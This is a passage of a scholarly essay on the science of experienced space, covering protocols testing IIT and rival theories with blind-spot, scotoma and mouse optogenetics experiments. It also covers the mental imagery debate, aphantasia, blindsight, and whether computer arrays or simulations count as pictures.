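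On Pennartz's view, the brain constructs experienced space by combining the retinotopic map with information about eye and head position, so other signals can make up for damage to part of the map. On Friston's view, experienced space is part of a model the brain uses to plan where to look and what to do, and the geometry of that space need not follow the anatomy. Corcoran and colleagues (2025) compare the three theories partly by the phenomena they try to explain and the kinds of explanation they offer. The theories differ a good deal here, since only IIT identifies experienced space with the causal structure of a grid.

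INTREPID has published protocols for three tests of spatial experience and a fourth on the role of active inference in awareness. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have published results from the spatial tests.

### The natural blind spot

Each eye has a blind spot a few degrees wide. The V1 neurons that correspond to it get direct input only from the other eye. The INTREPID theorists disagree about whether this difference in wiring affects how much space a person experiences there.

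*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks, each planned for 32 participants. Red and green glasses let the experimenters show an image to one eye at a time while both eyes stay open.

- In the distance task, people see two pairs of dots, one shortly after the other, and say which pair is closer together. One pair may lie on either side of the blind spot, and the other is always above or below it.
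- In the area task, they adjust a circle at the centre of gaze until it looks as large as a circle farther out, which either surrounds the blind spot or lies above it.
- In the motion task, a dot jumps between four positions, and people say which way its path curves. If space shrinks towards the blind spot, the path may look bent when it passes nearby.

The dots and circles stay clear of the blind spot's edges, because the brain tends to fill in a pattern that touches them. In the distance task, the gap between the dots is about 4 degrees wider than the blind spot, so a person with a 5-degree blind spot sees dots that are about 9 degrees apart. If the blind region added no space to her experience, the dots would look only 4 degrees apart.

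Tononi's side predicts some contraction, with medium confidence, because there is less visual cortex for that region, but they don't say how much. Pennartz's side predicts either no change or a modest contraction. Friston's side predicts no change on average but less consistent judgments, because the brain has less information about that region. IIT's supporters also expect less consistency, but they say they base this on general ideas about perception, not on IIT. Any difference between the theories must therefore show up mainly in the average.

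A large contraction already looks unlikely. In the 1990s, Srimant Tripathy and colleagues tested whether the brain joins the two sides of the blind spot as if nothing lay between them. They found little or no distortion and concluded that the brain compensates for the gap. The new protocol, which Tripathy also worked on, uses more participants and avoids the blind spot's edges, so it may detect a smaller effect.

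A small effect would be hard to interpret, however. Pennartz's side defines a "modest" change as one that only just reaches statistical significance. But an effect of the same size can be significant with 32 people and not with 10, so whether a change counts as modest depends partly on how many people are tested.

The glasses create another difficulty because the person's brain has the same connections whichever eye receives the dots. If wiring determines how much space a person experiences, it's unclear why the eye should matter. IIT's supporters predict a contraction when the other eye sees the dots, but only with low confidence, since what the two eyes see appears to fuse into one space. The comparison with dots above and below the blind spot therefore tests their theory better than the comparison between the eyes.

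### Holes in the cortical map

A scotoma caused by brain damage should provide a clearer opportunity to support IIT than the blind spot does. A stroke or injury can destroy part of the cortical grid, whereas most of the cortex corresponding to the blind spot is intact. Grasso and colleagues predict that the regions surrounding the scotoma will seem "sewn together".

Haun, Monai and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, plan to test this with patients who have damage to early visual cortex. They want patients whose scotoma is near the centre of gaze or covers a quarter of the visual field, so that dots can appear on either side of it. They exclude people who have lost half the field because there is nowhere to put dots on the far side. They aimed to recruit 24 patients per group and a similar number of controls, and were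 still collecting data when they submitted the protocol.

The experimenters first map each scotoma with a small flashing checkerboard. Then the patient sees two pairs of dots, each for about 0.4 seconds, and chooses the pair that looks farther apart. One pair spans the scotoma and the other lies in an undamaged part of the field. If dots 10 degrees apart across the scotoma looked as far apart as dots 7 degrees apart elsewhere, the space across the scotoma would seem to have shrunk by 30 per cent. Haun and colleagues estimate that, with about 300 trials and a fairly consistent observer, they could detect a change of about 6 per cent.

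Patients also compare triangles of dots, and those whose scotoma is a hole surrounded by working vision compare closed outlines too. IIT's supporters are particularly interested in this second group, because a hole would change which regions of the visual field connect to each other and might therefore distort experienced space more than a missing corner would.

There is already some evidence of contraction. In the "thin man" phenomenon, things that span a scotoma look compressed. But according to Haun and colleagues, the only earlier attempt to measure experienced extent across a cortical scotoma involved two patients looking at vertical lines. Even if the finding is reliable, it doesn't show that IIT is right, because neurons near the damage might start responding to stimuli that the missing neurons used to respond to, which could distort the brain's inferences about position.

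Soon after the injury, many patients don't notice that anything is missing. Haun and colleagues explain that, if IIT is correct, these patients don't see a blank patch because that region of experienced space no longer exists. Dennett's account of the blind spot could explain this without IIT. The distance judgments distinguish these explanations better, although Dennett's view doesn't make a firm prediction about them.

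Haun and colleagues will classify each patient as showing a contraction, no change or too little evidence to tell. If most patients show a contraction, this will favour IIT. If most show no change, it will favour active inference, and a mixture will favour neurorepresentationalism. (None of the theories predicts that the space will look larger.)

The rule for mixed results seems to favor neurorepresentationalism too much. The patients will have damage of different sizes in different places, and some may have working grids in higher visual areas, so even if IIT were true, one might expect contraction in only some of them. The researchers would need to show which kinds of damage go with contraction before using a mixed result to choose between these two theories.

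Scotomas that cover a quarter of the visual field usually border the vertical midline, so the test dots have to lie in both halves of the field, while the comparison dots lie in only one. People without brain damage might also judge the two arrangements differently, so the controls should help to show how much of any contraction comes from crossing the midline.

### Silent neurons in mice

IIT's claim that silent neurons contribute to experience is much harder to believe. *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) proposes to test it by using optogenetics to prevent quiet neurons from firing. Optogenetics makes neurons sensitive to light so that experimenters can switch them on or off.

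A mouse sees two striped patches, one on each side, and has to find the midpoint between them. It licks the spout on the left if the midpoint is left of centre and the spout on the right if it is right of centre. For example, if the patches are 80 degrees to the left and 100 degrees to the right, the midpoint is 10 degrees to the right, so the mouse should lick the spout on the right to get a drop of milk.

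On some trials, the experimenters shine light on V1 in the left half of the brain, which responds to the right side of the visual field. They avoid the neurons that respond to the right patch and a margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around them. IIT's supporters predict that the space on the right will collapse even though the neurons for the right patch still work. The mouse would have only the left patch to go by and would lick left more often.

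The background on the screen controls how active the other neurons are. With a grey background they should hardly fire at all. With a black one they should fire a little, but not enough to affect other areas. With a pattern of random noise they should have a normal level of background activity. The theories predict the following changes when the light comes on:

| Activity before the light | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
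|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | More left licks | No change | No change |
| Too little to affect other areas | More left licks | No change | No change |
| Normal background | More left licks | More left licks | A change in either direction |

IIT's supporters have high confidence in all three of their predictions. Friston's side has low confidence about the normal background, because suppressing it could make the mouse attend more to one side or the other.

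The teams in Amsterdam and New York plan to collect up to 21 sessions at each level of activity, from at least four mice, and to stop earlier if the evidence is clear enough. A pilot study with two mice suggested that the three backgrounds work as intended. With the grey screen, activity in V1 was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but this doesn't establish that V1 was silent, particularly with a sample of 137 neurons. The New York team will use an imaging method that can also identify neurons that don't fire, which should give a better idea of how quiet the cortex is.

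### Can anyone test a claim about silent neurons?

Paßler and Doerig's objection about briefly inhibiting a silent neuron applies to the mice too. If the neurons wouldn't have fired during that fifth of a second anyway, the mouse should lick as it would have without the light, whether or not its experience has changed.

If the mice start licking left, the most likely explanation is that some of the neurons weren't completely silent or that the light disturbed their neighbours. If they don't, their experience could still have collapsed without affecting their behaviour. We would learn little from either result about what truly silent neurons contribute.

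It's therefore surprising that IIT's supporters predict a change in licking with such confidence. The theory doesn't imply that a change in causal structure can change behaviour without changing any activity, and Grasso, Haun and Tononi's own grid and map behaved much alike despite their different structures. (Grasso and colleagues' 2026 paper even states the prediction about silent neurons the wrong way round. It suggests that neurons have to remain able to fire for silencing them to alter perceived extension. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts both the protocol and the theory.)

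One could defend the experiment by saying that the neurons are quiet but still ready to respond to their neighbours. Preventing those responses with light could then affect the mouse's choice. A predictive processing theorist could accept this explanation, because it attributes the effect to missing activity. Takahashi and colleagues plan control trials with a single patch to check whether the light interferes with the neurons that should still be working. These controls can rule out some ordinary explanations for a change in licking, but they can't show how a truly silent neuron could produce one.

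A better defence is that a theory can have untestable implications and still be well supported. Astronomers accept that some galaxies are too distant for anyone ever to observe, because their theories work well for the galaxies they can observe. If changes in wiring repeatedly altered experienced space as IIT predicts, we might likewise have some reason to believe its implications about silent neurons. But someone could propose a rival theory on which wiring matters only when it affects activity. That theory would make the same predictions about scotomas and the training experiment, so success in those tests wouldn't favour IIT over it.

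IIT's supporters also have some room to explain away a negative result, because the experimenters can't reliably switch off the quiet parts of the smaller visual areas beyond V1, and those areas might still provide a coarse experience of space. Takahashi and colleagues say that the theorists have committed to accepting the outcome, but also that a negative result alone shouldn't count for or against any theory. This caution is reasonable for a difficult experiment, but it means that a prediction made with high confidence could fail without counting much against IIT.

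We could still learn something useful from the experiment about normal background activity. Pennartz thinks this activity helps support experienced space, even in neurons that aren't responding to anything in particular. Switching it off can change the signals that other areas receive, which could explain a change in licking. The result could help decide between his theory and active inference, although Friston's side could accommodate many different results.

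Some IIT researchers have looked for a human example of experience with very little cortical activity. In 2024, Melanie Boly and colleagues described recordings from experienced meditators who could reach a state they called pure presence, which feels vast and luminous but contains no objects or thoughts. The meditators had less gamma activity in that state than when their minds wandered. Gamma activity is a fast electrical rhythm that tends to accompany neural firing. Grasso and colleagues connect this sort of "pure extendedness" with their claim about inactive neurons. The finding fits that claim, but some neurons were still firing, and they could have represented a large empty space.

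### What distance judgments can show

All these experiments rely on behaviour as evidence of how much space someone experiences. Smeets and Brenner argue that the brain estimates length and position separately, which is a reason for caution. If a patient says that two dots on either side of her scotoma look close together, she may have a wrong estimate of the distance between them without any contraction of her visual field.

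Using several tasks makes this explanation less plausible. If space really contracts around a blind spot or scotoma, distances should look shorter, areas should look smaller and nearby paths should seem to bend, all by consistent amounts. Separate errors of judgment would be less likely to produce this pattern. But Haun and colleagues plan to pool results across tasks in their main analysis, so a contraction in one task could offset the lack of one in another. They will also analyse each task separately, and these results may better indicate whether a single experienced space has changed.

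Judgments that stay accurate are just as hard to interpret. Someone who has had a scotoma for years has had many chances to learn how far apart things are, for example by moving her eyes so that both dots fall in the undamaged part of her visual field. Her brain might have corrected the experience itself, as Pennartz would expect. Or the dots might still look too close together, and she might have learned to allow for it. The experimenters try to avoid this problem by asking which pair *looks* farther apart rather than for a distance in degrees. This helps if the correction is deliberate, but not if it has become automatic. Testing patients soon after an injury would leave less time for learning, but many would be too ill to do hundreds of trials.

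The problem is more basic with mice because they can't describe what they experience. A person can say that she sees a patch but can't tell where it is, or that the space around it seems to have gone. A mouse that licks left might have lost the space on the right, failed to notice the right-hand patch, or noticed it without being able to use its position. Takahashi and colleagues accept that some perception of the patch might remain and that their experiment can't test for this. Even a correct lick wouldn't prove that the mouse experienced the patch, because the mouse could have responded through blindsight. The mouse experiment therefore gives much weaker evidence about experience than the patient study does, although it allows much better control over the neurons.

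## Mental imagery, and whether picture-like activity and experience come apart

When someone closes her eyes and imagines a cathedral, no image of a cathedral reaches her retina. If her visual cortex still contains something like a picture of one, her brain must have made it. Researchers can therefore use imagery to test whether picture-like activity and spatial experience can occur separately. Finding the activity without the experience would show that the activity isn't sufficient for the experience, and finding the reverse would show that it isn't necessary.

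### Turning figures and scanning maps

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of angular figures built from cubes and asked whether the two figures had the same shape or were mirror images. When the shapes matched, response time rose linearly with the angle between them, by about a second for every 60 degrees. People said they imagined one figure turning until it lined up with the other.

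The rate was much the same whether the figure had turned in the plane of the page, like a clock hand, or in depth, like a door. Turning a flat picture would be enough for the first task but not the second, because a turn in depth reveals hidden faces. So if people do this with an icon, it is probably more like Lehar's solid model than like the flat array of stars.

In 1978, Kosslyn and his colleagues ran a similar experiment on distance. People memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks. They then pictured the map, focused on one landmark, and imagined a black speck flying from it to another. The farther apart the two landmarks were on the map, the longer people took to press a button to say that the speck had arrived. Kosslyn concluded that mental images contain something like distance, as one would expect if their format were depictive.

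Redžepi, Avdagić and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery*, likewise take the rotation times to suggest a gradual transformation rather than purely propositional reasoning. But a gradual transformation doesn't require an icon. A computer can store a figure as a list of corner coordinates and turn it through 150 degrees in one step as easily as through 10. If it turns the figure one degree at a time instead, the larger turn takes longer. The straight line suggests that people go through the intermediate positions, but we can't tell from it what format they use to represent them.

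### Pylyshyn's reply

Pylyshyn explained the scanning times by tacit knowledge, which is knowledge people may not be able to state. People know that a speck takes longer to fly farther, so if they understand the task as recreating what they would see, they will make the imagined flight last longer too. Similarly, someone who imagines dropping a stone down a well can make the splash come later for a deep well, even if her mental image has no physical depth.

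He supported this by changing the instructions. When people imagined a light going off at one landmark and another coming on at a second landmark at the same moment, the distance between the landmarks no longer affected their response times. This shows that people can shift between two places in a mental image without crossing the space between them. The same is true of a paper map, since a reader can look at both places at once, so the result is compatible with the image being an icon.

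In 1982, Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker tried to avoid the effects of tacit knowledge by not mentioning images or scanning. They showed people some dots, removed them, and then showed an arrow. People had to say whether the arrow pointed at a place where a dot had been, and they took longer when the dot had been farther from the arrow. Pylyshyn answered that people could have moved their attention across the blank display, which has real distances. This is a good answer for tasks with a display, but not for tasks people do with their eyes closed.

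Tacit knowledge also explains the rotation times less well. Shepard and Metzler asked people to compare shapes, not to act out a rotation, and it isn't obvious why anyone would delay an answer to simulate one. Pylyshyn based a separate objection on his finding that people seemed to rotate a figure more slowly when the comparison that followed was harder, which would be odd if they were simply turning a whole picture.

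Even if Kosslyn is right about the format of mental images, these experiments provide little evidence about phenomenal space, because they measure how long people take to respond, not how they experience their images.

### Is there a picture in visual cortex?

Response times couldn't settle the matter, so Kosslyn turned to brain studies. In a 1995 scanning study, his team had people close their eyes and imagine objects at different sizes. Small images went with activity near the part of V1 that represents the centre of gaze, and larger images with activity farther out, as they would if people were seeing the objects. In 1999 his team had people memorise four sets of stripes and then compare them from memory, for example by length. Magnetic pulses over early visual cortex slowed people down both when they imagined the stripes and when they looked at them. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*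 cites Kosslyn's stimulation work as evidence that early visual cortex helps to cause imagery. The stimulation work is better evidence for this than the scans, but disrupting an area can't show that imagery depends on the area's spatial layout.

Later reviews of the scanning evidence contradict each other. *The neural correlates of visual imagery*, a 2018 meta-analysis, found that V1 was typically active during imagery, even with closed eyes. Spagna, Hajhajate and colleagues pooled 46 studies, 27 of them on visual imagery, in *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus* (2021) and found no evidence of imagery-related activity in early visual cortex. They found such activity in frontal and parietal areas and in a small region on the underside of the left temporal lobe, which they call the fusiform imagery node.

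One plausible way to reconcile these results is that averaging across people hides some of the activity. Dijkstra (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, points out that early visual cortex responds to fine visual details. Two people who imagine an apple will probably imagine different apples in different places, so the activity in their early visual cortex may differ too much to show up in an average.

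Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson (2026), in *Spiking the Mind*, suggest that imagery may not make neurons in early visual cortex fire more. Signals from higher areas to lower ones mostly adjust firing that is already happening, and often reduce it. Suppose two neurons prefer vertical stripes, two prefer horizontal ones, and all four normally fire five times a second. If imagining vertical stripes cuts the horizontal pair to three, average activity falls from five to four, but the difference between the pairs now indicates vertical stripes. The proposal would also help explain why imagined things usually look fainter than real ones. But nobody has yet recorded individual neurons in a person's early visual cortex during imagery, so it is still a hypothesis.

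The pattern of activity is therefore more informative than the amount. In a 2015 study, Thomas Naselaris and colleagues worked out which places and orientations each small piece of visual cortex responds to when people look at photographs, and used this to predict the activity a given picture should produce. People then recalled paintings they had memorised, and the researchers could identify the right painting among many random photographs well above chance. This is good evidence for the format claim for ordinary imagery, because the method assumes that imagined features activate the same parts of the map as seen ones.

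The pictures that some newer programs produce from brain scans are much weaker evidence. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, warn that these programs have learned what photographs usually look like and can generate a convincing one from very little brain activity. Researchers have produced convincing images from scrambled brain data by making many and choosing the best. In one comparison, judges matched a program's reconstruction of a simple shape to the right original 75.5 per cent of the time when someone had seen the shape, but only 50.2 per cent of the time when someone had imagined it, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

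### Imagery after brain damage

If the cortical map supports imagined space, losing part of the map should shrink that space. Martha Farah, Michael Soso and Richard Dasheiff reported such a case in 1992. To treat a woman's epilepsy, surgeons removed her right occipital lobe, the region at the back of the brain that processes the left half of the visual field. Before and after the operation, she imagined objects coming closer and estimated the distance at which each became too big for her image. A car 4 metres long, for example, spans about 44 degrees at 5 metres and about 21 degrees at 11 metres. If it started to overflow her image at 11 metres instead of 5, her imagined field would be about half as wide.

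After the operation, the woman's imagined field was about half as wide, but its height had hardly changed. Pylyshyn replied that she had already had time to learn how things looked with her reduced vision and could have used this knowledge to estimate the distances. The objection is fair, especially since only one patient was tested. But if the result is reliable, it supports the explanation claim more directly than most imagery research, because it links the size of the map to how much space someone imagines.

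Other patients keep their imagery despite damage to V1, in early visual cortex. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, describe a recent model of imagery based partly on such patients. Damage farther forward, in the left temporal lobe, more often impairs imagery. *Lesions Causing Aphantasia are Connected to the Fusiform Imagery Node* identified 12 people who lost their imagery after brain damage. The damage overlapped the fusiform imagery node in only five of them, but in all 12 it was in a place functionally connected to the node. *The Fusiform Imagery Node* argues that this region supports many kinds of imagery, including imagery of spatial relationships.

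These cases are strong evidence against the view that people need V1 to imagine things. They are much weaker evidence against the format claim, because many areas beyond V1 also have maps of the visual field and could hold the picture. They are also consistent with Farah's result, since her patient still had imagery after losing a whole lobe, including areas beyond V1. A person could also describe their images as perfectly vivid without noticing that the images had become narrower.

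### Activity without images

About 1 to 4 per cent of people say they have no conscious imagery. They have aphantasia, which researchers define as little or no voluntary visual imagery. Some of them still have images when they dream.

In 2025 Shuai Chang, Joel Pearson and their colleagues compared 14 people with aphantasia to 18 people with ordinary imagery. A cue told each person in the scanner which of two coloured, striped patches to imagine and where. The people with aphantasia rated the vividness of their images at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Dolan (2025) reports in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* that the researchers also used a more objective test. Imagining a pattern normally affects which of two competing patterns a person sees next, but it had little or no effect on the people with aphantasia.

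A computer program could still work out from activity in early visual cortex what both groups were trying to imagine. The groups differed when the researchers tested whether a program could transfer between seeing and imagining. According to Zhang and colleagues, this worked 43.9 per cent of the time for people with ordinary imagery and 26.2 per cent of the time for people with aphantasia, which was not significantly better than chance. (If the program had to choose among all the combinations of two patches and two sides, guessing would give 25 per cent.)

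Pearson thinks that people with aphantasia have images of a sort, but that these are too weak or distorted to become conscious. *Mind blindness decoded* (Matson, 2025) quotes him comparing this to a brain that does the maths but never shows the result on a screen. Dennett would presumably object to the screen metaphor, but Pearson's proposal doesn't depend on it.

A weak signal alone doesn't explain the results very well. Suppose three pieces of cortex respond to vertical stripes with (6, 2, 4) and to horizontal stripes with (2, 6, 4). A faint copy would be (3, 1, 2) or (1, 3, 2), and a program could still tell the two apart by comparing the first two numbers. But if imagining the stripes produced (2, 2, 5) or (2, 2, 3), a program trained on imagining could use the third number, while one trained on seeing would fail because the first two numbers no longer differ. Zhang and his co-authors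 also think a different code explains the failure more naturally than a weak signal does.

The activity was in odd places too. People with ordinary imagery had stronger responses in the half of the brain opposite the imagined patch, as they would when seeing it. In people with aphantasia, the responses were stronger on the same side as the patch. An earlier summary of the research, *Reliable and predictive non-perceptual representations in primary visual cortex* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), reports that people with aphantasia had responses on the usual side when they saw the patches. *The Role of V1 Fovea in Visual Mental Imagery*, which used a similar task, found that the patch could be decoded even from the part of V1 that represents the centre of gaze, although people were trying to imagine it off to one side.

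So V1 contained information about the patch, but not arranged as we would expect in a picture. A program can use any consistent difference in brain activity, even one that the brain doesn't use or that has nothing to do with a picture. People with aphantasia also had more activity than the other participants in areas associated with language and hearing. Perhaps they thought of something like "green, vertical, left", and this affected visual cortex indirectly.

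Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, deny that Chang and his colleagues found unconscious imagery. Scholz and colleagues require unconscious imagery to occur in the right sensory system, differ according to what the person is trying to imagine, and resemble the activity produced by seeing the same thing. Chang's results meet only the first two conditions. Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what unconscious images are supposed to explain. Philosophers posit them partly to explain how people with aphantasia succeed at visual tasks. This explanation assumes that the images have the same content and format as perception, and if either differs, it's unclear how they would help.

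I would be wrong to treat the basic findings as settled, however.

In the conference abstract *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, Horikawa (2025) reports that programs trained to decode brain activity during perception do work when people with aphantasia try to imagine things. *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* found that when blindfolded people with aphantasia just listened to sounds, V1 activity revealed which sound they were hearing, although they reported no images, but it didn't when they tried to imagine what they were hearing.

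Activity in early visual cortex need not involve a picture. *Decoding sound content in the early visual cortex of aphantasic participants* notes that researchers can identify sounds from this activity more accurately in people blind from birth than in blindfolded sighted people.

These studies weaken the idea that having specific information in V1 is enough for a conscious image. They don't yet refute the consciousness claim, which says that an iconic format helps to make a state conscious. Chang's results fit that claim fairly well, since the people who had images showed activity that resembled perception and the people without images didn't. If Horikawa's finding holds up, it will be a bigger problem for the claim, because the same perception-like activity would occur with and without an image.

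### Spatial imagery without visual images

People with aphantasia can do mental rotation. In 2024 Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Pearson reported that people with aphantasia were slower at it than other people but more accurate, and that their response times also rose linearly with the angle. So the linear rise that Shepard and Metzler found is not a sign that someone is experiencing a rotating picture.

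*Artificial Phantasia* (2025), which also tests language models on imagery tasks, argues that if the pictorial view were right, people with aphantasia should fail such tasks, and that their success makes a propositional format more credible. Many of them do say they use verbal strategies. But the pictorial view predicts failure only if the pictures have to be conscious. Kosslyn could say that people with aphantasia rotate icons without experiencing them, though he would then need evidence for the icons other than people's reports.

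Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, suggests that people with aphantasia typically lack object imagery but keep spatial imagery. Object imagery concerns how things look, including their colour and fine detail, and relies mostly on areas towards the bottom of the brain. Spatial imagery concerns where things are and how they would look or fit if they moved, and relies more on the parietal lobes. Redžepi and colleagues treat the distinction as a difference of emphasis, since many tasks use both kinds of imagery.

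If Phillips is right, a woman with aphantasia might think about her kitchen and be aware that the fridge is to the left of the door, without either of them looking any particular way to her. *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (2025) suggests saying only that people with aphantasia use spatial representations, which may or may not be image-like, and lack the visual experience that would normally go with them. That is a sensible way to describe the evidence from rotation tasks, but it leaves open whether the woman's awareness of the layout is an experience of space or just knowledge about it. This matters for phenomenal space because, if her awareness is an experience, imagined space doesn't need visual images, but if it is only knowledge, her case isn't evidence about how space feels.

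Her spatial imagery may not be fully intact either. *Missing images* reports that people with aphantasia remember fewer details about both where past events happened and how things looked. They also still see an extended world when they open their eyes, so aphantasia can't show that people perceive space without icons.

### People blind from birth

In 1976 Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback had people compare shapes by touch. People blind from an early age took longer when the angle between the shapes was larger, as sighted people do, although they were slower overall than sighted people. Nancy Kerr found a similar result for scanning in 1983. People blind from birth learned a layout of objects on a board by touch and took longer to move their attention between objects that were farther apart.

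These results are strong evidence against the idea that spatial imagery has to be visual, but not against icons, since someone could build a map-like representation from touch. They are also consistent with Pylyshyn's explanation of scanning, because blind people know too that greater distances take longer to cover.

In 1988, Aries Arditi, Jeffrey Holtzman and Kosslyn asked people to imagine an object at several distances and point to its left and right edges. Sighted people pointed to edges that were closer together when the object was farther away, as perspective requires, but people blind from birth didn't show this narrowing. This suggests that people can imagine a spatial layout without the narrowing that Rudrauf's projective model builds into experienced space. Rudrauf could answer that blind people have the same kind of field with a different depth setting, or that they were reporting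 the object's known size. But if perspective depends on having seen things in perspective, it is probably not a basic feature of every experience of space.

### Blindsight and invisible stripes

Perception provides a more direct test of whether spatial representation is enough for consciousness. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described D.B., a man who had lost much of his right V1 in an operation. When they showed him a light on his blind left side, he said he saw nothing. But when asked to guess where it was, he pointed close to it, and he could also guess correctly whether a line was vertical or horizontal. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

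D.B.'s brain must have represented where the light was, perhaps in the superior colliculus, which has its own map of the visual field. If he really experienced nothing, then a map can guide someone's hand to the right place without making him experience anything there. If the map is iconic, this weakens the consciousness claim. It is also a problem for the view that using a spatial structure to guide action is enough to make it conscious. It doesn't affect the explanation claim, which is about what gives a *conscious* state its spatial character.

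Phillips has argued elsewhere that people with blindsight may have faint experiences that they are reluctant to describe as seeing. Suppose a light produces a signal of about 5 and an empty place about 3, and the blindsight patient D.B. says "yes" only when the signal reaches 8. He will always deny seeing the light, but he can still choose the right place by picking the stronger signal. Some people with blindsight say they have a vague feeling that something is there. So blindsight is weaker evidence for unconscious perception than it first appears, though these doubts don't show that every case involves experience.

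Studies of people with normal sight provide similar evidence. In 2001 Sheng He and Donald MacLeod showed people stripes so fine that they couldn't tell them from a plain surface. Afterwards, people were less sensitive to stripes with the same orientation, so some neurons that respond to orientation had evidently registered the pattern. Visual cortex can therefore represent spatial detail that the viewer doesn't experience. But the viewers still had spatial experience, because they saw a plain surface that extended across part of their visual field. To test whether an icon can exist without any experience of space, researchers would need a case where the viewer sees neither the stripes nor an extended surface.

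## Whether a picture held in a computer's memory would count

In 1977 Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz wrote a computer program to model mental imagery. It formed images by filling in the cells of an array, but the array was not physically laid out like a picture inside the machine. If such an array can do everything an icon does, the layout of retinotopic cortex matters less than it seems, because the brain could keep an icon in neurons scattered anywhere. If it can't, a computer that processes images may lack something that a brain has.

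### Nine scattered cells

Take the three-by-three patch of sky from the beginning, with a white star at the top left and a red star at the right-hand end of the middle row. A computer could keep its nine cells at these memory addresses:

```
412  087  650
233  901  118
574  066  329
```

The program has a table that gives the address for each row and column. To get the value to the right of the centre, it looks up row 2, column 3 in the table and reads the red star at address 118. Addresses 901 and 118 are neighbours in the picture only because of the table. The two closest addresses, 066 and 087, belong to cells at the bottom and top of the picture. With a different table, the same nine values would form a different picture, or a single row.

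Most programs store a picture's rows one after another. Even then, the last cell of one row is stored just before the first cell of the next, although the two cells are on opposite sides of the picture.

The array is therefore a functional space. Kosslyn wrote in 1994 that a depictive representation could also be a functional space, in which points count as near or far only because of how a system reads and processes them.

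Pylyshyn objected that a functional space explains nothing by itself. People take longer to scan between landmarks that are farther apart. On a paper map, a finger moving from the white star to the red one has to cross the space between them. The program can reach address 118 in three steps through neighbouring cells, or go straight there. Its times will resemble people's only if the programmer makes it go cell by cell. Pylyshyn argued that this rule, not the array, explains the times, since a programmer could add the same rule to a list of sentences with coordinates. He thought functional space seems to explain scanning only because we tacitly assume that it behaves like real space.

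Kosslyn replied that the way a system accesses the array is enough to make it spatial for that system. This is more convincing if the access is fixed. If the hardware lets each cell pass data only to its neighbours, scanning has to go through the cells in between, without an added rule requiring it. But then the space is no longer purely functional, because the links are physical even if the cells are scattered. Pylyshyn seems right about an ordinary array in memory, where the program can reach any cell as easily as any other.

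His objection concerns response times, and a functional space might still be relevant to experience. Lehar allowed the cells of his model to be scattered as long as they interacted in the right way. Paßler and Doerig's criteria don't require a physical layout either, only that later processes use the relations between states. A picture file that no program opens would not meet these criteria, so a defender of functional space should attribute that space to the running system, not the stored data.

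### Analogue and digital pictures

Maley calls a representation analogue if some physical magnitude in it varies with the quantity it represents, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. A digital representation uses digits, whose value depends on their position. A computer that records brightness with four binary digits stores 7 as 0111 and 8 as 1000. Going from 7 to 8 changes every digit, whereas going from 7 to 15 (1111) changes only one. No physical magnitude in the memory increases steadily with brightness.

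On this account, a representation can be analogue without being continuous. A clock hand that jumps once a second is still analogue, because its angle increases with the time. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but it can also be analogue, because its rate of firing can increase with brightness.

If an icon must be analogue, it could be analogue in its layout, in what it has at each place, or in both. The names on the seminar seating plan are not analogue, but the distances between them increase with the distances in the room. The scattered array is analogue in neither respect. A defender could answer that the process is analogue even if the stored data are not, because when the program goes cell by cell, the time it takes increases with distance. But this again depends on a rule that the programmer chose.

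Requiring an icon in the brain to have an analogue layout is probably too strict. Two stars on either side of the vertical midline look close together, but the neurons that respond to them may be in different hemispheres. If physical distance had to vary with represented distance across the whole visual field, visual cortex would not count as an icon either. A better way to include visual cortex but exclude the computer's array would be to appeal to the connections between neurons.

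### Simulating a grid without being one

Integrated information theorists hold that only physical causes and effects count, so it makes no difference that a program treats two cells as neighbours. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. But a simulated addition really is an addition, so the comparison doesn't prove much unless we already know that experience is more like mass than like adding.

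Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) give a more detailed argument in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They analysed a small system of on/off units and a basic computer that simulates it. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) reports that the simulated system has four logic gates (P, Q, R and S) and the computer has 117.

A simple way for a computer to simulate four gates is to store the state that follows each of their possible states. Four gates have 16 possible states, so the full list takes 16 × 4 = 64 binary digits. The computer looks up the present state, records the next one and repeats. It goes through the same states as the original gates in the same order, though it needs several steps for each. With a different list, it simulates a different set of gates.

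The four original gates form a single irreducible system with its own cause-effect structure, but the computer as a whole has zero integrated information. In IIT, this is true of any system in which one part affects the rest without being affected in return, because there is no return link to cut and so nothing is lost. A computer's clock is typically such a part. Only small groups of gates within the computer have cause-effect structures, and these are trivial and would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience. Tononi and Boly, in *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, say that the result holds for computers of any size.

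In the physical row of units from A to E, B has a direct link to C. In a simulation of the row, B and C are stored digits, and the processor reads B's digit when it calculates what C will do next. B still affects C, since flipping B's digit would change C's chance of switching on. A functionalist will ask why this doesn't count as a sideways connection.

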